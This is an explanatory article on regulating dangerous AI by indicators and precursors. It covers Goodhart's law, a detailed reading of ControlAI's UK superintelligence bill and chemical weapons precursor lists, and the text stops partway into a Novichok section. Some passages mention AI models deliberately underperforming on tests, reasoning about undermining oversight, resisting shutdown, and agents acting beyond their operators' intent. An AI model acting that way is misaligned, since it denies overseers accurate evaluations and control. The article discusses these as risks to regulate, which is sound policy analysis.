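# Regulating dangerous AI by development indicators and precursors

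## What it means to regulate by indicator or precursor

Regulation by development indicators and precursors is an approach to dangerous technology in which the law attaches duties or prohibitions to something that comes before the danger. In artificial intelligence (AI) that something may be the computing power a developer uses, a skill such as breaking into computer networks, or a line of research such as building AI systems that do AI research. States already treat the ingredients of chemical weapons this way, as well as nuclear material, missile parts, some work with pathogens, and exports of fast computers. For AI the approach is younger. Probably the fullest attempt so far is the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill of September 2026. (Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that far exceeds human abilities or could overpower human authorities, though each law and proposal has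 its own definition.)

Most law on harm works after the event. A court finds who caused an injury, and the prospect of paying makes others careful. This is little use against a harm too large to repair. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for governing the most capable AI models, covers only models that could do harm so serious that remedies after the event would not suffice. A developer should therefore be able to tell whether a rule covers a planned model before building it, which isn't possible if the rule defines models by what they can do once finished. The rule can instead use the planned data, algorithms and computing power, but then somebody has to predict from the plan what the model will be able to do. According to the paper, nobody had a rigorous way of doing so in 2023.

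### Signs and causes

At this early stage, a regulator can target two kinds of stand-in for the danger. A *development indicator* is a measurable property of an AI system or project that suggests a dangerous capability is near, even if it does not help cause that capability. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack without human direction. A *precursor* is an input, an intermediate capability or a research result that helps bring the dangerous system about. Restricting a precursor removes some of the means of building that system, whereas suppressing an indicator may hide the danger without reducing it.

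A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to compare AI models, is mainly an indicator. A high score does not itself cause an attack on a network. If a law imposed a duty on models that scored 80% or higher, a developer could train its model to get some answers wrong, which would lower the score without reducing the model's skill.

Skill at hacking is both an indicator and a precursor. It is an indicator because a model that can break into a guarded network is probably also good at programming and planning long tasks. It is also a precursor because a system that can break into computers can use them to attack others, and without the skill it can do less. But a law that names hacking skill still has to measure it with some kind of test score, which has the same weakness as other indicators.

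Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, define precursors more strictly. Their "precursory capabilities" are "but for" skills, without which a certain action is impossible. They base the idea on the event tree, a diagram that nuclear safety engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which requires precision, hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold a tool. Pistillo and Stix suggest that an AI system, similarly, must be able to reason that others can affect it before it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight.

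Regulating an earlier cause gives earlier warning, but it also covers more innocent people. In the example of the thief, a rule based on hand-eye coordination would cover nearly everybody. Locksmithing skill is much more closely tied to burglary, but a rule based on it would still cover locksmiths, most of whom are honest.

Calling a precursor necessary is also a strong claim. If a precursor merely helps, restricting it slows one route and leaves the others open. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations (tests of what a system can do or tends to do), lists necessity among the assumptions evaluators make. If the precursor isn't necessary, a developer may build a dangerous model without first seeing the precursor that was meant to warn them. Evaluators also assume that their test tasks measure the precursor, and that the dangerous capability requires enough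 additional computing power for a test to be run after the precursor appears and before the danger does.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats the same problem as one of timing. In the intended case, evaluators find the precursor early enough for developers to add safeguards. The scheme can fail if the dangerous capability follows so quickly that it arrives before the next scheduled test, or if it appears with no precursor ahead of it. The second failure is possible only if the precursor was never necessary or the two arrive together. A regulator who relies on a "but for" claim therefore needs the claim to be true and the precursor to appear well before the danger. As of 2024, *Declare and Justify* found no good methods for determining that one capability will arise before another.

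### Four choices in every designation

Naming an indicator or a precursor in law is an act of *designation*, and whoever drafts one has four things to settle.

Drafters can list the items a rule controls, or they can write a catch-all clause that covers anything with a specified purpose or effect. Developers can tell whether a list covers their work, but the list leaves out anything new. A catch-all clause covers new items too, but developers have to judge for themselves whether their work qualifies.

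A list of dangerous capabilities has to be revised as technology and society change. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers having an expert regulator keep and update the list. This allows for learning, but the list could prove too rigid for the pace of AI, or regulators could gradually widen it until it overburdens developers, which the paper calls "regulatory creep". A legislature can limit this creep by fixing the factors the regulator must weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm, although estimating those would be difficult and contentious. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) would have national or international standards bodies agree on a common set of precursory capabilities by consensus and update it regularly. Consensus gives the list authority, but the list becomes outdated while the members work towards agreement.

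The third choice is the threshold, the level at which the duty begins. It can be a fixed number, such as an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), or it can change over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a formula that would lower the threshold as algorithms improve, much as US statutes adjust sums of money for inflation. Alternatively, the rule could cover only models that developers expect to outperform the best ones already shown to be harmless. That comparison is difficult because a new model trained with less compute than a known safe one may still be more capable, thanks to better data or a better algorithm.

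The last choice is what happens once a project crosses the threshold. The mildest consequence is a duty to report. Pistillo and Stix want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about a precursory capability as soon as internal tests reveal it, before release. A stricter law might demand precautions, such as guarding the model against theft, or require a licence, or ban the work. This choice should shape the others. A threshold that would be intolerable for a ban can be sensible for a reporting duty, because a developer flagged by mistake only has to do some paperwork.

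### Counting the mistakes

A designation can be over-broad, catching activities that do not carry the danger (false positives), or under-broad, missing activities that do (false negatives). How many of each a rule produces depends heavily on how rare the danger is, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

Suppose 2 of 100 AI projects are dangerous, and an indicator flags 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. On average it produces 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true flags and 0.1 × 98 = 9.8 false ones, so about 16% of its flags are right (1.8 / 11.6). Most flags are wrong, even though the indicator classifies 90% of each group correctly, because there are 49 harmless projects for every dangerous one. If 20 of the 100 projects were dangerous, 69% of the same indicator's flags would be right.

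A few years later in this example, the *technical baseline*, meaning what ordinary and accepted technology can do at a given date, has risen, and 60% of the harmless projects pass the threshold. The indicator still catches 1.8 dangerous projects, but it also flags 58.8 harmless ones, so only about 3% of the projects it flags are dangerous. Although nobody has amended the rule, it now flags most of the industry and is much less useful as a filter.

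Age can also work in the other direction, and here the kind of threshold matters. Where the line is a level of skill, general progress carries harmless projects over it. Where the line is an amount of some input, progress lets dangerous projects slip beneath it, because developers learn to do more with less. *Frontier AI Regulation* makes this point about computing power. Say that cheaper methods cut the catch rate in the example from 90% to 45%, with the false flags unchanged:

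| Invented case | True flags | False flags | Dangerous projects missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 | about 16% |
| Harmless projects grow more skilled | 1.8 | 58.8 | 0.2 | about 3% |
| Dangerous projects need less input | 0.9 | 9.8 | 1.1 | about 8% |

A regulator would quickly notice the problem in the second row, because some 59 developers would complain. The problem in the third row is worse for safety and much harder to notice, because the number of flags barely changes and the missed projects don't appear in any statistics.

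### Goodhart's law

So far, the projects in the example have not responded to the rule. Real developers read it and can adapt, which raises a problem economists met half a century ago. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes how it arose. At the Bank of England around 1970, he estimated how much money people in the UK wished to hold and found quite a stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping direct limits on bank lending, because if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, interest rates alone could keep money under control. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. Narrow money, which the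 Bank had not chosen as its main measure, remained predictable.

Goodhart largely attributes the failure to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates and so changed the behaviour behind the estimate. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead. Goodhart also noticed that similar estimates were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in whichever definition of money the central bank had adopted as its preferred indicator. He made the point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 conference paper, later reprinted in a collection as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He wrote that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something.

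The version of Goodhart's law most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Goodhart through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997, online since 2009), an article on the auditing of British universities.

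As a slogan, Goodhart's law is too general to help anyone draft legislation. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G, can observe only a proxy M, and sets a threshold on M. For AI, G is how dangerous a project is, and M is its score on some indicator.

- *Regressional*: M equals G plus random error. Projects with very high scores tend to have high danger and also a large error in their favour, so they are on average less dangerous than they look. This happens even if nobody cheats, and no choice of imperfect measure avoids it.
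- *Extremal*: the relationship holds over the range that people have observed and fails beyond it. An instrument that reads too low in winds above its design tolerance is their example. An indicator calibrated on weak models might fail in the same way on strong ones.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. A teacher who changes the marks on a test has raised M and taught nobody anything.
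- *Adversarial*: other people, with goals of their own, know what the regulator is measuring and act accordingly. A developer might split one large project into two that each stay below the line.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing a measure too far doesn't help the goal, and *strong* when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When such errors are fairly common, an extreme score is more likely to reflect error than the goal, and pursuing it can do harm. A regulator would face the strong form if the developers who scored lowest were the ones best at hiding things.

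Gaming an indicator doesn't reduce the danger, because an indicator is only a sign of it, but a developer who gives up a necessary precursor to stay under a threshold makes the project safer, whatever the motive. This is the best argument for designating causes where the regulator can find them, though it applies only to the precursor itself, since a developer could still game the test that measures it.

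### Rules and standards

One response to gaming is to write the law more loosely, so that developers have no exact threshold to stop just short of. Lawyers discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose meaning emerges only later.

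Kaplow separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when it does so, a distinction that his *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) restates. A rule can be crude, such as a single number for every AI project, or detailed, such as a long technical annex. Much of the over-breadth that people blame on rules comes from crudeness, and a drafter can reduce it by working out more detail while still using rules.

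For dangerous AI, the question of timing is more serious. If a judge decides what a standard means only after the event, the regulator again faces the problem that led it to look for precursors. A licensing authority can avoid this by applying an open standard to a plan before work starts, but this causes delay and gives officials a good deal of discretion. *Frontier AI Regulation* expects any definition to be over-inclusive and asks for clear exemptions, fixed in advance, for models with no reasonable probability of being dangerous. Small and academic developers would then know they were exempt without having to ask, and the authority could use its judgement on the remaining projects.

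## The UK superintelligence bill and its three kinds of precursor

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill mixes rules with standards. It names several precursors but sets no numerical threshold for any of them, and it leaves most of the detail to a minister. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, presented it to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his speech that day as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law.

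The clause numbers and quotations in this section come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The September version differs in small ways. Parliament's title for the bill omits "Security", as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The definition of superintelligence quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". This should make no legal difference, because a singular word in a UK statute normally includes the plural.

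The draft does not use the phrase "development indicators", but it uses "indicators" three times, with a different meaning each time. In clause 8 they are warning signs that a developer ignored, in clause 12 they are signs that should make a supplier of computing power suspicious, and in clause 13 they are measurements that count as evidence of a gain in skill. Only the clause 13 meaning is close to a development indicator in the sense explained above.

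### A ban defined by power over the state

Clause 3 defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the UK because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition doesn't include a test score or a comparison with human intelligence.

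Clause 3 doesn't require autonomy either. Sobel and ControlAI had earlier proposed an amendment to another bill, and the definition in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covered only systems that could act autonomously and escape human oversight. Under clause 3, a system would count even if a hostile army directed it at every step, provided it could defeat the British authorities. The draft also leaves unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. Evading the police is much easier than neutralising an army, although the condition of serious damage to national security would exclude ordinary crime.

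Clause 7 makes it an offence to develop an ASI system, and clause 9 makes it an offence to deploy or operate one. These bans would be very hard to enforce on their own. Nobody can test a system against clause 3 before it exists, and once it exists, it can defeat the authorities, including the police who would arrest its developer. Most of the bill's practical effect therefore comes from how it treats precursors.

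### Resources, skills and accelerants

ControlAI's draft has three categories of "ASI precursor": resources, accelerants and skills. Resources and accelerants qualify because they help bring about superintelligence. A skill qualifies if people could reasonably regard greater proficiency in it as "indicative of proximity" to an ASI system, which is a test for an indicator rather than a precursor.

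| | Resources (clause 4) | Skills (clause 5) | Accelerants (clause 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | A measurable input, essential to work that materially contributes to ASI | A capability whose growth suggests that ASI is near | A research goal that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible |
| What the minister must name | Compute | Cyberattack; human manipulation; acquiring money; developing high-risk technology | Automated AI research and development |
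| Main consequence | Suppliers keep registers and file returns (clause 12) | Developers take precautions against "material" improvement (clause 13) | Prohibition (clause 14) |
| Penalty attached to that clause | Civil penalty | Fine, at a level set by regulations | Up to life imprisonment, or a large fine for a company |

*Compute* in clause 4 means how much calculation a stock of specialised AI chips can perform, not the amount used to train a model. The draft limits neither, but its rules on compute are meant to let the government see who has the chips. The Home Secretary, the responsible minister throughout the draft, can designate a supplier of compute as a regulated provider, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply. A regulated provider must record who its customers are, how much compute each one gets and, so far as it knows, what they want it for. It must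 also file regular returns on its total capacity and its largest customers. Every supplier, regulated or not, must report any suspicion that somebody is using its compute for an offence under the bill.

This works less well for a developer that owns its data centres. Clause 12 extends to anyone who "controls" compute in the UK, so the Home Secretary could designate such a company. But its customer register would be empty, because it supplies nobody except itself. The government would learn the company's total capacity but very little about how the company was using it, unless an inspector visited.

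The four *skills* count only if a system can exercise them independently, without meaningful human control over the steps that produce the outcome. A system still counts as independent if a person merely hands over a password or carries out its instructions. Cyberattack means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts that OpenAI's agents attacked real companies in the summer of 2026, so some existing systems probably meet that definition. Acquiring money means obtaining enough funds, credit or income to pay for things like infrastructure and staff. High-risk technology includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as robots and vehicles that can cause physical harm. Manipulation covers persuading or deceiving people into acts that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious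 harm, but excludes acts of expression that the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions that developers must take to avoid "material" improvements in these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data and make sure training doesn't reward the skills. They would also have to watch for other abilities that could carry over, as ordinary programming might into hacking. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The regulations can name particular tests and thresholds as evidence, but not as conclusive proof.

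That last provision is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law. A developer who trained a model to do badly on the official test would gain little, because an expert could still conclude from other evidence that the model had improved. But an honest developer couldn't be sure of complying, even if its model stayed within the limits on every official test.

Because clause 13 measures improvement instead of skill, it can also be stricter on a weaker system than on a stronger one. Suppose that the best AI systems solve 90 of 100 hacking exercises, and a small company's new model solves 30 where its last one solved 10. An expert would probably call this a meaningful increase, so it would be material, though the model remains far behind existing systems. Another company that operates a system scoring 90 without changing it has made no improvement. It is also unclear what the comparison should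 be when a developer trains a model from scratch and there is no earlier version.

The one *accelerant* that the minister must name is automated AI research and development, defined as the goal of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". The draft's examples of such research include choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, generating training data and designing chips. A system has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage. It's hard to measure a laboratory's progress toward this goal, but a simpler problem with the wording is that a laboratory could stay outside the definition by having somebody sign off each stage, even if that person didn't understand what they were approving. For skills, clause 5 expressly disregards human involvement that is "nominal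 or perfunctory", but clause 6 has no equivalent for accelerants.

### From a precaution to a life sentence

Clause 7 largely undoes the gradation between the three regimes, which on their own require paperwork for compute and precautions for skills, and ban only automated research. It prohibits activities designed to "facilitate" the development of an ASI system. Under subsection (2), these include any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a listed skill. They also include work on an accelerant, so clause 14 mostly repeats clause 7's prohibition.

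Suppose a British security company builds an AI system that, without human direction, breaks into clients' networks with their permission and reports the weak points. If the company deliberately trains the system to become much better at this, clause 7(2) classes the training as facilitating ASI. Clause 7(3) prevents the company from arguing in its defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the training was a sideline to other research. The draft has no exemption for defensive work. Given the penalties, a court might well look for a narrower reading, but little in the text supports one.

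Suppose instead that the company was only trying to build a better programming assistant, and the hacking skill was a side effect. The training was not designed to improve a listed skill, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the other form of the offence, reckless disregard. This normally requires proof of two things: that there was a substantial risk the work could develop ASI or facilitate its development, and that the company ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. Clause 8(2) presumes a substantial risk wherever the work has led to a material improvement. If the company had also skipped a prescribed precaution, and the lapse was connected with the risk, clause 8(3) would treat that as sufficient proof of recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. A company that had taken every precaution would have a reasonable chance of acquittal, since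 the prosecutor would still have to show that it had acted unreasonably.

Clause 8(3) of ControlAI's draft expressly allows for contrary evidence, but clause 8(2) does not. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a defendant cannot rebut the presumption of substantial risk, however trivial the improvement was in context. The draft also defines a "material" improvement only "for the purposes of" clause 13, although clauses 7 and 8 use the same phrase. The definition therefore covers the lesser offence but not the one that carries a life sentence. A court would probably apply the clause 13 definition to clauses 7 and 8 as well, though the drafters could have specified this in one line.

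Clause 13 requires the burden of the precautions to be proportionate to the risk that a developer's work will produce a material improvement. This limits the Home Secretary in writing the regulations, but it does not protect a person charged under clause 7.

An individual convicted of a clause 7 offence faces up to life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum would be £200 million. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about £274,000 a day for the same company. The court must also order the company to forfeit the relevant models, data, code and hardware, and must normally have them destroyed. Employees who take part are also liable unless they can show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence,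 could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

Penalties on this scale give developers a strong reason to keep quiet about an unexpected jump in skill, or to avoid testing for one. Clause 23 seems intended to address this. It requires the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme within six months of the bill becoming law, so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter people from reporting accidents. The scheme would protect only developers who had taken prescribed measures beforehand, so its effectiveness would depend on regulations that nobody has written.

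### Secret tests and emergency orders

The Home Secretary could send inspectors to check whether developers are complying, in what the draft calls "challenge inspections". Under clause 25, an inspector could enter business premises, copy records, require access to any AI system there, and test it or have someone else test it. The inspector could also order the developer not to watch or record the test, and not to keep or disclose its design, content or detailed results. The government would be allowed to publish only general conclusions.

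Keeping the tests secret guards against the adversarial form of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Developers can't train a model for a test they have never seen, and the government can reuse the test. But secrecy also makes a mistaken result hard to challenge.

Test results could lead to an emergency direction under clause 29. The Home Secretary can issue one if they reasonably believe that a listed skill in an AI system has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The developer need not have broken any rule. A direction can require the developer to stop or change an activity, or to stop using particular systems or computing power, for up to six months. To renew a direction, the Home Secretary must review the grounds and lay a statement of reasons before Parliament. Disobeying a direction is an offence with a maximum sentence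 of two years.

Clause 29 is about how skilled a system is, whereas clause 13 is about how much it has improved, so clause 29 could reach the company in the earlier example that operates a very capable system without changing it. Clause 29 also has more safeguards than most of the draft. The Home Secretary must consider how severe and imminent the risk is, and whether something less restrictive would do. The direction must state the evidence or assessment behind it. That may be awkward when the evidence comes from a secret test, because clause 25 forbids any disclosure from which somebody could work out the testing methods.

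Clause 26 separately allows the Home Secretary to issue a *suspension notice* if they reasonably believe that somebody has broken the law or is likely to. There must also be a material risk that the activity will contribute to ASI. The draft sets no maximum length for these notices and requires no report to Parliament. It doesn't provide for an appeal against either kind of order, so a developer would have to seek judicial review, which mainly examines whether a decision was lawful and reasonable.

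### How the lists would change

ControlAI's draft lets the Home Secretary add to each category by regulations, and parliamentary control varies. Regulations under the negative procedure stand unless either House votes against them, while those under the affirmative procedure need Parliament's approval.

- A new resource needs only the negative procedure, which is the draft's default.
- A new skill needs the affirmative procedure.
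- A new accelerant was evidently meant to need the affirmative procedure too, but the clause contains a mistake.
- The Home Secretary can put a compute supplier on the register of regulated providers simply by giving it notice, whereas taking one off needs the affirmative procedure.

The compulsory entries are harder to change, which makes the lists much easier to extend than to shorten. The Home Secretary "must" name compute, the four skills and automated AI research. If one of them turned out to be a poor guide to danger, the minister would still have to name it unless another Act removed the requirement.

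A skill or an accelerant has legal effect only once regulations specify it, and the draft sets no deadline for those regulations. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. If the Home Secretary had not made the regulations by then, developers would face the general ban on ASI with none of the specific rules about precursors.

The bill's most interesting provision for updating is the "precautionary assessment" in clause 13. Before prescribing any precautions, the Home Secretary must lay before Parliament a statement of the threats they address and how each precaution is supposed to reduce the risk. The statement must also give evidence that the precautions are adequate together and restrict no more than they need to. The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months. This would expose weak reasoning about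 precursors fairly quickly, which a bare list doesn't do. However, the review covers only the precautions, so a minister could conclude that a precaution against manipulation no longer made sense and still have to keep manipulation on the list of precursors.

Several cross-references in the May draft are wrong, probably because the drafters inserted subsections and didn't renumber:

- Clause 6(5) applies the affirmative procedure to regulations under "subsection (5)", which is itself. The power to add accelerants is in subsection (4). Read literally, the default would apply, and a minister could create a new crime punishable by life imprisonment under the weaker negative procedure.
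- Clause 6(3) defines material autonomy for the purposes of "subsection (3)", again itself, when it should refer to subsection (2).
- Clause 20 sets the fine for an offence under clause 13(7). That subsection contains the minister's duty to review the assessment. The offence is in 13(9).
- Clauses 18 and 25 refer to clause 14(1), but clause 14 has no subsections. Clause 25 also lists 12(9) among the duties on suppliers, though it is a power of the minister.
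- Clause 34 refers to clause 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", which is in clause 35.

All of these mistakes are easy to fix, but the ones in clauses 6 and 20 affect who can create a crime and what the punishment is, and courts tend to read criminal statutes strictly.

### The sponsors' case and the government's answer

Sobel argued as early as December 2025 that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In his September speech, which Pinsent Masons quote, he told the Commons that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He said such a system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, so building one in Britain would amount to putting a "rogue power" inside the country's data centres. He presented the bill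 as a matter of national sovereignty.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, disagrees with people who share this fear but would prefer to slow AI development down. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues that a slower route to superintelligence would end in the same danger, and that governments can prohibit superintelligence while leaving other AI development alone.

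If Sobel and Miotti are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, they have a strong case for banning it. The case for the bill's particular precursors also depends on the listed skills appearing early enough to give warning, and on developers being able to hold those skills back without giving up much ordinary AI. Neither follows from superintelligence being uncontrollable. The precautionary assessment would require the Home Secretary to produce evidence on these points, but only after Parliament had made the four skills compulsory precursors.

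The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel presented it. A ban was not the "right approach", according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), though ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. They did not dispute that AI was becoming more dangerous. A day earlier, the AI minister had told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He also cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute, in which the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

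The government gave fuller reasons on 11 September, when it rejected a different proposal, an emergency power to shut down AI systems. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The same objection applies to the bill, because under clause 38 work done wholly outside the UK is not an offence. An American company could therefore build superintelligence in America without breaking this law.

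The sponsors accept that a national ban isn't enough and regard the bill as a first step towards a treaty. Clause 32 would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, and clause 33 would require at least one ministerial meeting with other countries every six months. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel urged the government to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to start talks. More than 70 MPs and peers made a similar request in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September. As Stan reports, they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Whether a British ban would persuade other governments depends on diplomacy.

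Without government support, the bill has little chance of becoming law. Private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce, seldom get enough parliamentary time, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for 13 November 2026. On 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. The UK still had no binding regulations for the most powerful systems, and Lake planned to call on the government to introduce them.

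## Chemicals: lists of precursors and the substitutes that follow

The word *precursor* comes from chemistry, where it means a substance used to make another. Governments have controlled chemical precursors by treaty for more than three decades, so they know a good deal about how well lists work when people try to evade them. Of the two main treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their intended use, and uses its lists mainly to decide what governments must declare and open to inspectors. The UN's 1988 convention on drug trafficking relies much more on its lists, so a drug maker who finds an unlisted substitute can avoid most of the controls.

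### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its definition of a chemical weapon covers every toxic chemical and precursor except those "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided that the types and quantities fit the purpose. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*.

*Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's workplace safety department, DOSH, lists the purposes for which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals. They include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't rely on their toxicity, such as for rocket fuel.

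The condition about quantities makes the test easier to apply because inspectors can weigh chemicals without having to judge intentions, which they can't see. If a government says it makes a nerve agent only to test gas masks, a few hundred grams would fit that explanation, but fifty tonnes would not.

The criterion covers chemicals that no drafter could sensibly list. Industry makes chlorine in enormous quantities, partly to disinfect water, and it is on none of the Convention's lists. When international investigators concluded in 2016 that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine from helicopters, this counted as the use of a chemical weapon without any amendment. Governments therefore have to ensure that people use toxic chemicals and precursors only for permitted purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, calls this "a very broad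 obligation" in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

Most companies can tell where they stand under such a broad rule because they know they aren't making weapons. Making ink and making poison gas are different activities, even when both start from the same chemical. The main difficulty in copying the criterion for AI is that a developer could build a superintelligence with peaceful intentions and still lose control of it, so a peaceful purpose is much weaker evidence of safety. ControlAI's draft bill therefore does not allow good intentions as a defence.

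### Three schedules

The Convention's three schedules list the chemicals for governments to monitor routinely. The drafters chose and graded the chemicals by how dangerous they are, how close they are to a finished weapon, and how much civilian industry uses them.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Sarin, VX | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene |
| Link to weapons | A past weapon, a close chemical relative of one, or a last-stage precursor | Toxic enough to be a weapon, or important for making a listed one | A past weapon, or important for making a listed chemical |
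| Civilian use | Little or none | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Often in large commercial quantities |
| A site must declare | More than 100 g a year, for a research or medical laboratory | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | More than 30 tonnes a year |
| Routine inspections | Every declared site | From ten times the declaration threshold | From 200 tonnes a year |

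The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* presents the criteria as factors for governments to take into account, which leaves room for judgement. A chemical that has never been used as a weapon can belong in Schedule 1 if its structure is closely related to that of a listed agent and it probably has comparable properties. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) lists the absence of large-scale commercial production as a factor for Schedule 2. The Schedule 3 factors, which India's national authority (NACWC) reproduces in its *Annexure on Chemicals*, include past use as a weapon.

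Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, yet it is in Schedule 3, the most lenient, because manufacturers of plastics need a great deal of it. Ranking chemicals by danger alone would have imposed the strictest regime on ordinary factories, so the drafters also considered the burden of false positives when they set schedules and thresholds. The UK government's guidance for chemical companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), requires an advance declaration from any site that will produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year, 300,000 times the amount at which a research laboratory must declare a Schedule 1 chemical. By contrast, the criteria for precursors in ControlAI's draft concern only a skill's connection with superintelligence, so a skill qualifies whether a handful of laboratories need it or the whole software industry does.

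Thiodiglycol shows why the Convention needs the general purpose criterion as well as the schedules. Manufacturers use it in inks and textile dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. Sites that make, process or consume more than 1 tonne a year must declare their activity, and routine inspections start at 10 tonnes. Inspectors could not infer a buyer's purpose from any such threshold. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold more than 1,000 tonnes to Iraq, whose government used it to make mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, after prosecutors showed that he knew what the chemical was for. A purpose test fully covers this kind of sale, but proving the purpose can take years, and in this case the proof came long after the gas attacks.

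The schedules therefore work as a warning system, and the Convention extends it to other chemical plants. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year must usually be declared, because its equipment might be suitable for making weapons.

### Novichok and the late amendment

The poison used on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury on 4 March 2018 was not then on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals. ChemistryViews reports that the British government identified it as A-234, one of a group of nerve agents known as Novichoks. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, the Soviet Union had developed Novichoks before the convention took effect in 1997. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had made the programme public in 1992.

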